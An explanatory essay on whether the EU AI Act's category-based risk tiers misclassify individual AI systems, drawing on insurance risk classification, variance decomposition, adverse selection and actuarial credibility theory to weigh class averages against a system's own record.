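# Do Category-Based Risk Tiers Misclassify Individual AI Systems?

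## What risk tiers do and how they can be wrong

A risk tier is a legal category of AI systems that all carry the same duties because lawmakers presume they pose similar risks. The best-known law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, and software that ranks job applicants is a typical member of its high-risk tier. In an invented example, two vendors sell such software and have the same duties, but Tool A wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in every 1,000 applications it screens, while Tool B wrongly rejects one in every 20.

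A regulator could have decent reasons for that. Neither product has a track record before it goes on sale, but anyone can read what it is for in the sales material. Measuring the error rates later requires access to the vendors' data and an agreed way of deciding who was qualified. According to *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025), supporters of tiers also expect them to make compliance clearer for companies and enforcement more consistent. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) adds a political motive, which is that a government can satisfy both the public and the industry by banning the uses that alarm people most and leaving low-risk products alone.

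Risk, for the purpose of comparing systems, is expected harm. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, write it as a sum:

Risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

E stands for each harmful event, P(E) for its probability and s(E) for its severity. The legal definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is looser and refers only to a "combination" of probability and severity.

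A regulator can seldom work out that sum before a product is on sale, so the law relies on a proxy, an easily observed trait that stands in for risk. One proxy is a system's intended use, and a tier based on it is a use-based tier. Another is the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. A compute threshold is a cutoff set at some number of FLOP.

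### The tiers of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page for the public, lists four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Even these bans have exceptions. For example, Gasiola and colleagues point out that an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons.

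The next tier is high-risk, which a system can enter by two routes. One is a list of uses in an annex to the Act, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or rating credit, though a listed system can leave the tier if it passes a test in Article 6. The other is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as a safety component in robot-assisted surgery. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) lists the main duties as a conformity assessment before sale, human oversight and extensive technical documentation. The tier determines which duties apply more than how much work they take. Gasiola and colleagues note that the requirements scale with a system's purpose and its concrete risks, so Tool B's vendor should have more to do than Tool A's.

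The tier below high-risk carries transparency duties, for example for chatbots and systems that generate synthetic images. A system can be subject to both these and the high-risk duties. All other systems have no mandatory requirements. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, places the vast majority of applications in the group with few or no duties, including spam filters and computer games.

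The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own systems. Extra duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP of computation. One product can involve both the risk tiers and the general-purpose rules, as when a vendor builds a CV-sorting tool on a large language model.

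The duties for listed uses were to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to the law firm Steptoe, the amendment entered into force on 27 July.

| Part of the Act | Examples | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025; for AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, 2 December 2026 |
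| General-purpose models | Large language models | 2 August 2025 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, image generators | 2 August 2026; for marking the output of generators already on sale, 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk, listed uses | CV sorting, exam scoring, credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, regulated products | Safety components in surgical robots | 2 August 2028 |
| Everything else | Spam filters, games | No mandatory tier duties |

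The stated reasons for the delay were that technical standards and national authorities were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since published one of the standards for high-risk systems. Because of the delay, no provider has to meet the high-risk duties as of December 2026, so the evidence on how well the tiers sort systems comes from trial classifications, legal analysis and comparison with other fields.

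Some systems will stay outside the duties even after the start dates. If a vendor has sold one unit of a design before the relevant date, later units remain exempt until the design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The date of first sale is therefore another proxy, and it looks like a poor one. If Tool B goes on the market in November 2027 and Tool A in January 2028, only Tool A, the more accurate product, carries the duties.

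### Assignment error, proxy error and drift

Someone who complains that the law has misclassified a system may have any of three failures in mind, and they call for different repairs.

An assignment error puts a system in a tier where it would not belong if the rules were applied correctly. Tool B's vendor might describe the product as a document search engine and skip the high-risk duties. People also make honest mistakes. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of one large industrial company classify AI systems with a web-based questionnaire, and watched 11 of them do it. The question about banned practices concerned the system's intended use, but several of the 11 thought of ways someone might misuse it and often reached the wrong answer as a result. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those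 named the question about other EU product laws and the outside assessments they require. These reports of difficulty don't show how often people misclassified systems.

Software also makes assignment errors. The *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested an automated classifier that sorted written scenarios into the Act's levels. About 18% of the scenarios it labelled high-risk belonged in another level, and it missed about 12% of those that were high-risk. It also confused the transparency and minimal levels, in both directions. Real products are probably harder to sort than scenarios written for a test.

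A system can be assigned to the wrong tier only if the rules determine a correct one, and sometimes they don't. An early study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, cited in *Between Innovation and Oversight*, examined more than 100 AI systems. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not determine the tier of the remaining 40%. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, which should reduce the number of unclear cases.

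In a proxy error, the system is in the tier that the rules prescribe, but its own risk is far from the level presumed for that tier. Tool A is an example if one wrongful rejection per 1,000 applications is a low level of harm for hiring software. Better guidance won't fix this, since the rule itself classifies products by purpose, regardless of their error rates. *Bounding the Black Box* cites a related complaint by the legal scholar Ebers that the Act's categories are predefined and inflexible.

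Drift is a change in a system's risk after classification, caused by a change in the system, its users or its setting. Suppose a retailer launches a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries, and a year later customers are asking it which medicines they can safely combine. The classification was right at launch. The Act's term for later changes, "substantial modification", covers only unforeseen changes to the system itself that affect its compliance or alter its intended purpose. It does not apply here, because only the customers' questions have changed. Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after sale, but the chatbot's provider has no such duty, so regulators are least likely to hear about a rise in risk that begins in a low tier.

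*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) goes further and argues that risk in complex systems is not a static property of an artefact. If that is right, tiers would go out of date, but so would the result of any one-off test of an individual system.

### Needless duties and missing duties

Each of these failures can make a tier too strict for a system, which puts needless duties on a safe product, or too lenient, which leaves a dangerous product without duties it should have.

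The 2026 amendment drew complaints of both overregulation and underregulation. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects to overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real". The amendment took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules and directed the Commission to write equivalent requirements into separate machinery law. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), of the European Trade Union Confederation, fear underregulation. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind a stack of boxes, so the emergency brake never engages.

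Their worry about a two-year gap seems overstated. The replacement rules must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day the Act's own duties begin for AI in other regulated products, so a forklift maker gains no extra time if the Commission meets its deadline. Their other worry, that the replacement rules may be weaker, can't be settled until the Commission has written them.

The two errors differ in how much harm they do and whom they harm. Needless duties waste a vendor's money and time, but the vendor's loss is roughly capped because it can withdraw a product that would cost more in compliance than it is worth. Withdrawal can also hurt people the product would have helped, such as patients. Missing duties mostly hurt people outside the company, and some of that harm is irreversible. This error is also harder to notice, because a vendor knows what it spent on compliance and will complain about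 it, whereas an applicant whom Tool B rejected may never learn that software was the reason.

Because of this imbalance, a tier can be wrong about most of its members and still be worth having. In a hypothetical tier of 100 systems, three are dangerous. Duties cost €200,000 per system and prevent €10 million of harm on each dangerous one. Applying them to all 100 costs €20 million and prevents €30 million of harm, a net gain of €10 million, although 97 vendors bear duties that prevent no harm. A tier produces a net gain when the share of dangerous systems exceeds the cost of the duties per system divided by the harm they prevent per dangerous system, which is 2% in this case.

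With the same numbers, an assessment that found exactly the three dangerous systems would save the €19.4 million spent on the other 97, minus the cost of the assessment. An assessment that found only one of the three would have a slightly lower net benefit than the blanket rule (€9.8 million against €10 million), even if it were free.

### Harm by which measure, and above what line

A system can be called misclassified only against a stated measure of harm and a stated cut-off. If Tool A in the earlier hiring example screens two million applications a year and Tool B screens 20,000, Tool A wrongly rejects 2,000 qualified people a year and Tool B 1,000. Tool B's rate of wrongful rejections per application is fifty times Tool A's, but Tool A does twice as much harm in total. A cut-off of one wrongful rejection per 100 applications makes only Tool B high-risk. A cut-off of 1,500 wrongful rejections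 a year makes only Tool A high-risk, and one of 500 a year includes both.

Gasiola and colleagues show how much room for interpretation this leaves. A system may be very unlikely to cause harm in any one interaction but likely to cause it at least once in a year. Severity is also hard to measure. In its impact assessment for the Act, the Commission concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money. Yet the EU's court has ordered the Commission to pay one person €400 for an unlawful transfer of personal data.

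Expected harm can also rank a possible catastrophe below a small but certain harm. An event with a severity of one million units and a yearly probability of one in ten million adds only 0.1 units to a system's expected yearly harm, while a single unit of harm that is certain to occur every year adds 1. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act avoids this problem by putting severity before probability. On that reading, both hiring tools start in the high-risk tier because losing a job unfairly is serious, and Tool A's low error rate matters only afterwards, as a possible reason to remove it from the tier. A critic who calls Tool A misclassified is judging it by expected harm, which may not be the standard the legislators intended.

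Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating risk in the Commission's documents, from the impact assessment to its later guidelines. They warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever calculation gives the lowest tier. For instance, a provider that counts only observed harms can estimate its risk at zero by collecting very little data. According to *Bounding the Black Box*, no major framework, in Europe or elsewhere, has defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

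Insurance is a useful comparison because insurers also group members by observable traits and charge them based on a class average, knowing that the members differ. But insurers measure the harm in money and later see much of it in claims. They have also had to decide how much a member's own short record should move that member's price away from the average. A regulator would face the same choice with Tool A and Tool B.

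## How insurers build classes and measure the spread inside them

An insurer wants to charge each customer roughly that customer's expected cost, which nobody knows. Walters (1981), in *Risk Classification Standards*, describes three ways of estimating it. An underwriter can inspect the customer and make a judgment. The insurer can count the customer's own losses, but accidents are rare, so this may take many years, and by then the customer may have changed. Or the insurer can charge the average recent loss of a large group of similar customers. Car and home insurers rely heavily on group averages because the premium on one policy is too small to pay for much individual attention.

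Tiers for AI follow the same method, except that lawmakers had no record of losses from which to work out the averages.

### What makes a good class

Actuaries in the United States classify risks under a professional standard, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005), known as ASOP 12. The American Academy of Actuaries' *On Risk Classification* (2011) explains much of the reasoning behind it.

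Members of a class should have similar expected losses, a property actuaries call homogeneity, but their actual losses can differ a lot. Two drivers with the same chance of a crash belong in the same class even if only one of them crashes this year. A class also needs enough members for its average to be reliable. Actuaries use the term "credibility" for how much weight a body of data deserves as a predictor.

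Class boundaries have to be clear, so that every customer fits into exactly one class. ASOP 12 contrasts "blindness", which is open to argument, with "vision corrected to no better than 20/100", which an optician can check. At first, the AI Act's tiers didn't meet this standard, since the appliedAI Institute couldn't determine the tier of 40% of the systems it examined.

Customers shouldn't be able to easily manipulate the trait insurers use to classify them. The Academy's example is a health insurer that gives a discount for gym membership. People can join and never go, and only they know whether they intend to. Smokers can pass a urine test by quitting for a few days, so life insurers also ask about tobacco on the application form, and a false answer can void the policy. An AI vendor's statement of intended use resembles the answer on that form, since the vendor writes it and is deterred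 from lying largely by the penalty.

Under ASOP 12, an actuary can use a trait to classify risks if losses vary with it, whether or not the trait causes them. Some life insurers charged smokers more long before anyone could fully explain how smoke causes cancer. *Risk Classification*, a draft textbook chapter by Finger, describes car underwriters who would like to rate young drivers on "maturity" but can't define it objectively, so they use age, sex and marital status as proxies. An actuary deciding whether to classify AI systems by training computation would likewise ask whether harm rises with it, even though the computation doesn't itself hurt anyone.

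Measuring the trait also has to be worth the money. In one of Finger's examples, low-mileage drivers cost an insurer $80 a year, average ones $100 and high-mileage ones $125. Checking each driver's mileage costs another $20, so the three groups pay $100, $120 and $145. The drivers gain practically nothing from being classified correctly, because even the low-mileage group pays as much as an average driver cost before the check.

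Technology can let insurers measure traits that were once too expensive to measure. By 2012 the US insurer Progressive had analysed five billion miles of driving recorded in real time. It concluded that driving behaviour had more than twice the predictive power of any other rating factor, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Key driving behaviours better indicators of risk than traditional rating variables* (2012). The claim is the company's own, but it shows how a newly measurable trait can predict risk better than the proxies.

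Lastly, the Academy advises against large jumps between neighbouring classes. Life insurers group people by single years of age, so a customer just over a line pays only slightly more. A split into "under 65" and "over 65" would be unacceptable. The AI Act's tiers look more like that two-way split. A system just inside the high-risk tier carries all of that tier's duties, while one just outside may carry none, so a small error in classification can burden a vendor with a whole compliance programme.

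### Finer classes have less data

These criteria conflict, especially homogeneity and credibility. The Academy's example is an insurer that rates people by occupation and replaces the single class "nurse" with a list of nursing specialties. The members of each new class are more alike, but the insurer has less data on each class.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 nurses, each with a 2% chance of a claim each year. It expects 200 claims, and chance alone will typically move the total by about 14, or 7%. If the insurer splits the nurses into 20 specialties of 500, it expects 10 claims in each, and chance will typically move that number by about three, or more than 30%. One unlucky year could therefore make a specialty look a third riskier than the rest.

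Finger reports that US car liability insurance began with a single class, had three before the Second World War and later had nine. In 1965 an industry rating bureau introduced a plan with 260 classes, which it cut to 217 five years later. Competition and cheaper computing pushed the number up, and larger markets could support more classes because they produced more claims. The Academy holds that no single classification is statistically correct for a given set of risks, and the right choice depends on the purpose.

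A regulator would run out of data much sooner than a car insurer. Splitting hiring software by industry, employer size and model type would soon leave only a handful of products in each class. One solution is credibility weighting, which keeps the broad class but adjusts for each product's own record, giving more weight to more reliable records.

### Splitting the variance

Variance measures how widely a set of numbers is spread: it is the average squared distance from the mean. When a population is divided into classes, the variance of its members' true risk splits exactly into two parts:

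Total variance = between-class variance + within-class variance

The between-class part of the spread comes from the distances between the class averages and the overall average. The within-class part is the spread among members of the same class. The classes "explain" the between-class share of the total. If that share were 100%, knowing a member's class would reveal its risk exactly.

For example, two classes of equal size might have mean risk scores of 10 and 14, with a standard deviation of 3 in each. The overall mean is 12, and each class mean is 2 away from it, so the between-class variance is 2² = 4. The within-class variance is the standard deviation squared, 3² = 9. The total variance is therefore 13, and the classes explain 4/13 of it, or about 31%.

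Suppose lawmakers want to put duties on every system that scores above 12, and use membership in the higher class as a proxy. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, about 25% of the lower class scores above 12 and about 25% of the higher class scores below it, so about a quarter of all systems are misclassified. Random assignment would misclassify half, so using the classes halves the errors.

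Many of the errors are large. The misplaced members of the lower class score 13.8 on average, almost the same as the average for the higher class. About one in eleven members of the lower class is riskier than the typical member of the higher class.

Moving the cut-off to 13 raises the overall error rate only slightly, to 26%, but changes the mix of errors. Now only 16% of the lower class lacks duties it should have, while 37% of the higher class has duties it doesn't need. A regulator who cared more about missing duties than needless ones couldn't see this change from the overall error rate alone.

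The share of variance explained and the share of members misplaced are also less closely linked than the example suggests. In *A Study of Risk Assessment* (1979), Woll imagines ten equally sized groups of drivers, with 1 to 10 accidents per 100 drivers a year, and divides them into two classes in four ways. The table adds a cut-off of 5.5 accidents to Woll's example.

| Groups in the lower-risk class | Variance explained | Drivers on the wrong side of 5.5 |
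|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3% | 40% |
| 1, 2, 5, 7, 8 | 10% | 40% |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | 44% | 20% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 76% | 0% |

The second division explains three times as much variance as the first but misplaces just as many drivers. The last division misplaces no drivers, although a quarter of the variance remains within the classes. An insurer would keep trying to reduce that variance because it wants a price for each driver, but a regulator who only needs to know which side of the line a system falls on could stop there.

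### How much car-insurance classes explained

In the 1970s several groups tried to measure this share for real drivers. SRI International published the best-known study in 1976. Woll reports that the Massachusetts State Rating Bureau drew on it for the estimate that existing classes explained about 30% of the differences in drivers' expected losses. That is close to the 31% in the two-class example, so if drivers followed the same pattern, classes would put about a quarter of them on the wrong side of a midpoint.

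The Bureau used the figure against the insurers at the state's rate hearings. It argued that with so much unexplained, a class average was a poor guide to what any one policy would cost, and that the state should stop setting prices by expected cost alone. According to the Massachusetts volume *Automobile Insurance Risk Classification*, the state then made the individual driving record the primary basis for differences in premiums.

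Woll thought SRI's method was biased against the insurers. Nobody can observe a driver's true risk, only the number of accidents, which is partly luck. Even if all drivers were identical, some would have no accidents and others two. SRI assumed that each driver's accidents follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare random events at a constant rate, in which the variance equals the mean. It therefore subtracted the mean from the variance of the accident counts across all drivers and treated the rest as real differences between drivers.

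Woll objects that a driver's rate isn't constant. Traffic, weather and the amount of driving all vary by chance, which adds to the variance of the counts without creating lasting differences between drivers. SRI's method treats that extra variance as differences between drivers that the classes failed to explain, so its result is a lower bound on the share the classes do explain. With moderate fluctuation, the best division in the ten-group example would appear to explain 59% of the variance when it really explains 76%.

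The correction makes a fairly small difference when Woll applies it to the 13 driver classes used in Massachusetts. The classes explain 8.9% of the variance on SRI's assumption and 11.8% on one version of Woll's. Adding each driver's claims over three years raises these figures to 28.9% and 26.4%. The results come from a simulation, because the state had no claims histories for individual drivers at the time, and they leave out other rating factors such as where the driver lives. They aren't directly comparable with SRI's 30%, which came from different data.

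Woll also wrote that there was "no evidence whatsoever" that good drivers were overpaying and bad ones underpaying. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 12% figure, unless territory and the other factors accounted for most of the rest.

The best data in Woll's paper are records of about 2.5 million drivers in North Carolina over four years. Drivers with no accidents in the first three years had 5.6 accidents per 100 drivers in the fourth, those with one had 9.9, and those with two had 15.7. If the earlier accidents had been pure luck, the three groups would have had the same rate in the fourth year. Woll could use this pattern to estimate the variance of true risk without SRI's assumption. Drivers differed a great deal, with the standard deviation of their underlying accident rates almost as large as the average rate.

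But drivers with clean records still have accidents. In the same table, about 74% of the drivers who had an accident in the fourth year had been accident-free for the previous three, because most drivers have clean records.

Insurers had a good but limited answer to the Bureau. Critics pointed out that classes overlap, so that some young women cost more to insure than some young men, and concluded that insurers shouldn't use sex at all. Finger replies that these critics appeal to accuracy while asking for a less accurate system. If the overlap is the problem, the remedy is to add variables.

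Walters argues that even if statistics show that a class must contain low-risk members, nobody can identify them, so calling the class unfair is "bordering on a philosophical game". But this defence depends on the low-risk members being unidentifiable, and Walters's own first standard says that a class should contain no "clearly identifiable subsets" with significantly different expected losses. Once someone has measured the error rates of Tool A and Tool B, the two hiring products from the earlier example, a class that contains both fails this standard.

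### Adverse selection and the efficiency of categories

Insurers refine their classes partly for fairness and partly to avoid adverse selection, in which customers use what they know about their own risk in a way that costs the insurer money. Finger gives an example in which an insurer charges everyone $150, although group A costs $100 per person to insure and group B costs $200. A rival offers group A a lower price, and members of group A switch to it. The first insurer is left with mostly group B, loses money and has to raise its price, which drives out any remaining members of group A.

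ASOP 12 cites nineteenth-century assessment societies, which failed after selling life insurance at rates that did not vary with age. More recently, life insurers that were slow to separate smokers from non-smokers lost non-smoking customers to competitors.

In a model the economists Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1976, customers know their own risk and insurers don't. A single policy for everyone can't last, because a rival can offer a cheaper policy with less cover that attracts only the low-risk customers. If the market settles at all, high-risk customers buy full cover at a high price and low-risk customers buy partial cover at a low one. The low-risk customers lose out, because they would pay a fair price for full cover, but an insurer that offered it would attract the high-risk customers too.

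Categories can ease this problem, because insurers can use a visible trait to infer information that customers would otherwise keep to themselves. Michael Hoy showed in 1982 that imperfect categories don't necessarily benefit everyone, and that the outcome depends on how insurers compete. Keith Crocker and Arthur Snow found in 1986 that if the trait costs nothing to observe, the customers who gain from categories gain enough to compensate, in principle, those who lose. This isn't guaranteed if observing the trait costs money.

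That condition has become harder to meet. Wykle (2023) points out in *Risk Classification* that age, sex and marital status are practically free to observe, whereas newer factors such as credit scores come from data companies that charge for them. Wykle expects competition to force insurers to buy so much data that consumers pay more overall. *Premium Justice*, an article in the *University of Chicago Business Law Review*, argues that adverse selection can't justify a blanket objection to community rating, the practice of charging everyone the same price.

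The insurance analogy supports crude tiers for AI more than one might expect. Observing a system's intended use costs almost nothing, while testing the system seriously costs money. If the economics of insurance carried over to AI, sorting systems by intended use would be easy to justify, and individual testing would have to be worth what it costs.

### Where the comparison with insurance fails

Only some of this reasoning carries over to regulation. An insurer can tolerate a large spread inside a class because its errors cancel out. If it charges 10 to everyone in the lower class of the worked example and 14 to everyone in the higher one, it overcharges some customers and undercharges others by the same total, so its books balance. A regulator's errors don't cancel out, because extra paperwork for Tool A does nothing for the applicants whom Tool B wrongly rejects. A favourable class average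 can still justify a tier, as in the earlier example of 100 systems, but it doesn't help anyone harmed by a system that the law placed in too low a tier.

Adverse selection also works differently in regulation, because vendors can't decline a legal duty the way customers can decline a policy. No rival regulator can offer safe products lighter rules for the same market, so grouping safe and dangerous systems together doesn't set off a price spiral. The strongest commercial argument for finer classes therefore doesn't apply.

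The American Academy of Actuaries warns that even compulsory schemes can suffer adverse selection if members keep some options, and an AI vendor can still withdraw a product, redesign it or describe its purpose differently. In insurance, low-risk customers leave because the price exceeds what they expect to lose. But in a tier with roughly fixed compliance costs, the products with the least revenue leave first, and low revenue isn't evidence of low risk.

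The absence of competition also has a drawback. An insurer finds out that its classes are badly drawn when it loses its best customers and then its profits, but a regulator gets no such warning about its tiers and has to look for the errors.

Looking for them requires data on harm, which is insurers' greatest advantage. One of Walters's standards is that actual experience must be able to confirm or correct the differences between classes. Drivers have a reason to report a crash because the insurer pays for it, but a vendor has no comparable reason to report a wrongful rejection. Without records of harm, nobody can calculate either part of the variance for AI systems. SRI's method and Woll's gave different estimates of how much drivers differ even with millions of accident records, so any percentage for AI tiers would need much wider error bars.

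Insurers and regulators also have different aims. *Rate-Making Process in Property and Casualty Insurance* describes insurance as a way to pool risk and share losses; safety incentives come second. Workers' compensation insurers once tried rates designed mainly to reward safe workplaces, but the rates became so inequitable that, with rare exceptions, insurers had to give them up. A regulator's purpose is to prevent harm, so it would have no reason to keep even a perfectly homogeneous tier if the tier's duties prevented no harm.

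Regulators have an advantage over insurers because an AI system can be tested repeatedly before it is sold. A testing laboratory can run 10,000 applications through Tool B before the first employer buys it, whereas an insurer can't make a new driver take the same trip 10,000 times to see how often it ends in a crash. The laboratory's results are useful only if the test applications resemble the real ones.

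## How credibility weighting combines a class average with one system's record

An insurer covering a machine shop for worker injuries can estimate next year's cost from the average for all machine shops or from the shop's own accident record. The two estimates usually differ. Whitney, in *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918), asked how far the shop's record should move its rate from the class average. Actuaries call this adjustment experience rating.

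Whitney listed four things that affect how much weight a shop's own record should get. A shop with more workers has a more reliable record. If machine shops differ a lot in their true risk, an unusual record is more likely to reflect a real difference than luck. If the class average rests on little data, the shop's record deserves more weight. The effect of the accident rate is harder to guess, because more accidents make both the record and the class average more reliable.

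Whitney thought the question of how to weigh an individual record against a class average didn't arise in life insurance, since people die only once, or in fire insurance, since fires are too rare for one building's record to mean much. Insurers had to rely on class averages in both. The worst harms from AI systems are probably closer in frequency to fires than to minor workplace injuries.

### The formula

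Actuaries settled on a weighted average:

Estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × class average

Z = n / (n + K)

K = variance of a single observation / variance of true risk across members

Z is the credibility weight, and n is the number of observations in the member's own record, such as years of driving or audited job applications. The numerator of K measures how much single observations of one member vary by luck while its true risk stays the same. The denominator is the within-class variance. K has the same units as n, and when n equals K, the member's record and the class average get equal weight.

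Suppose hiring tools wrongly reject a qualified applicant in 2% of applications on average, and the tools' true rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Each audited application is either a wrongful rejection or not, so a single observation has a variance of about 0.019. The variance of the true rates is 0.02², or 0.0004, so K is about 48 applications. Now suppose an audit of 48 applications screened by Tool B, the less accurate of the two hiring products in the earlier example, finds three wrongful rejections, or 6.25%. The estimate is halfway between that and the 2% class average, at about 4.1%. Tool B's true rate is 5%, so in this case the estimate is closer than either the audit result or the class average. With the 10,000 test applications that a laboratory could run, Z would be above 0.99 and the class average would hardly affect the estimate, provided the tests resembled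 real use.

When harms are rare, a system's own record can carry little weight. Suppose a class of systems averages one serious accident per million uses, and the systems' true rates also have a standard deviation of one per million. K is then about one million uses. A system with 100,000 uses and no accidents would get a Z of 0.09, so its estimated risk would be only 9% below the class average.

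The reason is clear in Whitney's version of the formula, which replaces n with the number of accidents a typical member of the class would have had over the same exposure. In the example that number is 0.1, so even a fairly dangerous system would probably have had a clean record.

The insurers' committee that Whitney worked with dealt with this by putting deaths and permanent total disabilities in one group and all other losses in another, weighting each group separately and adding the results. It also left out the part of any catastrophic loss above a certain amount. A regulator could similarly give a lot of weight to a system's record of common errors and almost none to its record of disasters.

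### Why the blend beats either source alone

Actuaries usually judge an estimate by its expected squared error, the average squared difference between the estimate and the true risk. Suppose the true risks in a class have a variance of 4, a single observation has a variance of 36, and each member has three observations.

An insurer that gives everyone the class average has an expected squared error of 4, the average squared distance between the members' true values and that average. An insurer that uses only each member's own record avoids this error but is exposed to random variation in that record. Averaging three observations reduces the variance from 36 to 12, so its expected squared error is 12. For the blend, K is 36/4 = 9 and Z is 3/(3 + 9) = 0.25. Its expected squared error is 0.25² × 12 + 0.75² × 4 = 3.

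| Observations | Z | Error of class average | Error of own record | Error of blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 4 | 36 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 27 | 0.75 | 4 | 1.3 | 1 |

With three observations, replacing the class average with the member's own record would triple the error. A system's own record is a worse guide than the class average until the system has more than K observations, which is a problem for anyone who wants to abolish tiers and judge each AI system only on its own history. The blend is also only modestly better than the class average at first. It reduces the squared error by exactly the proportion Z, so a credibility weight of 0.10 means a 10% reduction.

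Bühlmann proved in *Experience Rating and Credibility* (1967) that Z = n/(n + K) gives the smallest expected squared error of any fixed weighting. Luck adds Z² times the variance it causes in a member's own record to this error, and real differences between members add (1 − Z)² times the variance of true risk. The error is the sum of these two parts because luck averages out to zero whatever a member's true risk is. Raising Z increases the first part and reduces the second.

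The proof requires only the two variances, whatever distribution the losses follow. This is useful for AI harms because nobody knows their distribution. In 1970 Bühlmann and Erwin Straub extended the result to members with different amounts of exposure. Each member's own record gets the weight Z = w/(w + K), where w is the member's exposure, such as a company's payroll or a fleet's mileage.

Whitney wrote that people would have to set K by judgment. Almost fifty years later, Bühlmann noted that nobody had worked out how to estimate the two variances directly from data. Actuaries now have standard methods for this, but an AI regulator would have little data to apply them to.

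A regulator can guess Z fairly badly and still benefit from blending. In the example with three observations, any Z between 0 and 0.5 gives a smaller error than the class average alone. Using half the ideal weight, 0.125 instead of 0.25, gives an error of 3.25 and keeps three-quarters of the gain. Giving the record too much weight is riskier. A Z of 0.75 gives an error of 7, compared with 4 from ignoring the record.

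Even when its average error is low, the blend can misjudge unusual members of a class, which should matter to regulators. If a member's true risk is 6 points above the class average, three observations move the estimate on average only a quarter of the way from the class average to the true risk, leaving it 4.5 points too low. The blend overestimates the risk of an unusually safe member in the same way. For a regulator, these two errors don't cancel out as they do in an insurer's pricing.

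Bühlmann thought squared error was not enough justification by itself, so he added an argument from the actuary Paul Thyrion that members with identical records should, as a group, pay exactly what they cost. To achieve this, the insurer must estimate each member's risk as the true average for everyone with that record, which it can calculate with Bayes' rule if it knows how risk is distributed in the class. The credibility formula is the best straight-line approximation to that average.

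The credibility formula can come very close to the Bayesian answer. *Credibility*, a textbook chapter, describes a class in which half the drivers average 0.05 claims a year and half average 0.15, and the insurer can't tell which are which. Bayes' rule gives an expected 0.0975 claims next year for a driver with one claim-free year, and 0.123 for a driver with one claim in that year. The credibility formula gives 0.0976 and 0.122. K is 40 years in this class, so a driver's own record would need to cover 40 years to get as much weight as the class average, even though the bad drivers average three times as many claims as the good ones.

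### The older rule

Before Bühlmann's proof, many American actuaries used a rule from a 1914 paper by Albert Mowbray, who asked how large an employer's payroll had to be before its own losses gave a dependable rate. In this approach, called limited fluctuation, actuaries choose a standard, such as a 90% chance that the observed average is within 5% of the true one, and calculate how many observations would meet it. An employer with at least that many gets a Z of 1, and one with fewer gets a Z equal to the square root of the fraction it has of the required number.

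*Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, another textbook chapter, applies both methods to a small employer's dental insurance. The employer's 30 observations average $593, and the standard rate is $700. The 90% standard requires 123 observations, so Z is √(30/123) = 0.49 and the new premium is $647. The chapter then adds three hypothetical groups of employees to show how much true costs might differ between groups. With those figures, K is only 2.6, so Bühlmann's Z for the same 30 observations is 0.92 and the premium is $602.

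The methods disagree because limited fluctuation ignores how much members of the class differ. If every employer had the same true cost, any difference in their records would be luck and the right weight would be zero, but limited fluctuation would still give this employer 0.49. Its standards of 90% and 5% are also arbitrary. A regulator might still like it because it doesn't require estimating the within-class variance and it limits how much a rating changes from year to year.

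### What has to be true for the formula to work

The formula requires each member's risk to stay the same over the period of its record. Bühlmann calls this homogeneity in time, as distinct from homogeneity across members, which the formula doesn't require. If risk is constant, then an accident twenty years ago is as informative to an insurer as one last year. *Credibility* notes that data often contradict this condition. It is probably the least realistic of the conditions for regularly updated AI products.

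The observations must also be independent once the member's true risk is known. A bug in a hiring tool might make it reject every applicant with a foreign degree. 500 such applications would then be closer to one observation than to 500, and counting them separately would make Z much too high. Bühlmann's proof also covers related observations, but the formula n/(n + K) no longer applies to them.

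Credibility weighting requires a new member to be like a random draw from the class. If a vendor builds a hiring tool in an entirely new way, the class average may be a poor starting point, but the formula would still pull the estimate towards it.

The basic formula treats the class average as known. Suppose the average in the earlier example is instead an estimate with an error variance of 4. The expected squared error of using it for one member then rises from 4 to 8. The ideal Z rises from 0.25 to 0.40, as Whitney's reasoning would suggest, and the blend's error rises from 3 to 4.8. The blend is still more accurate than either source alone, but less accurate than a known class average used alone, which would have an error of 4.

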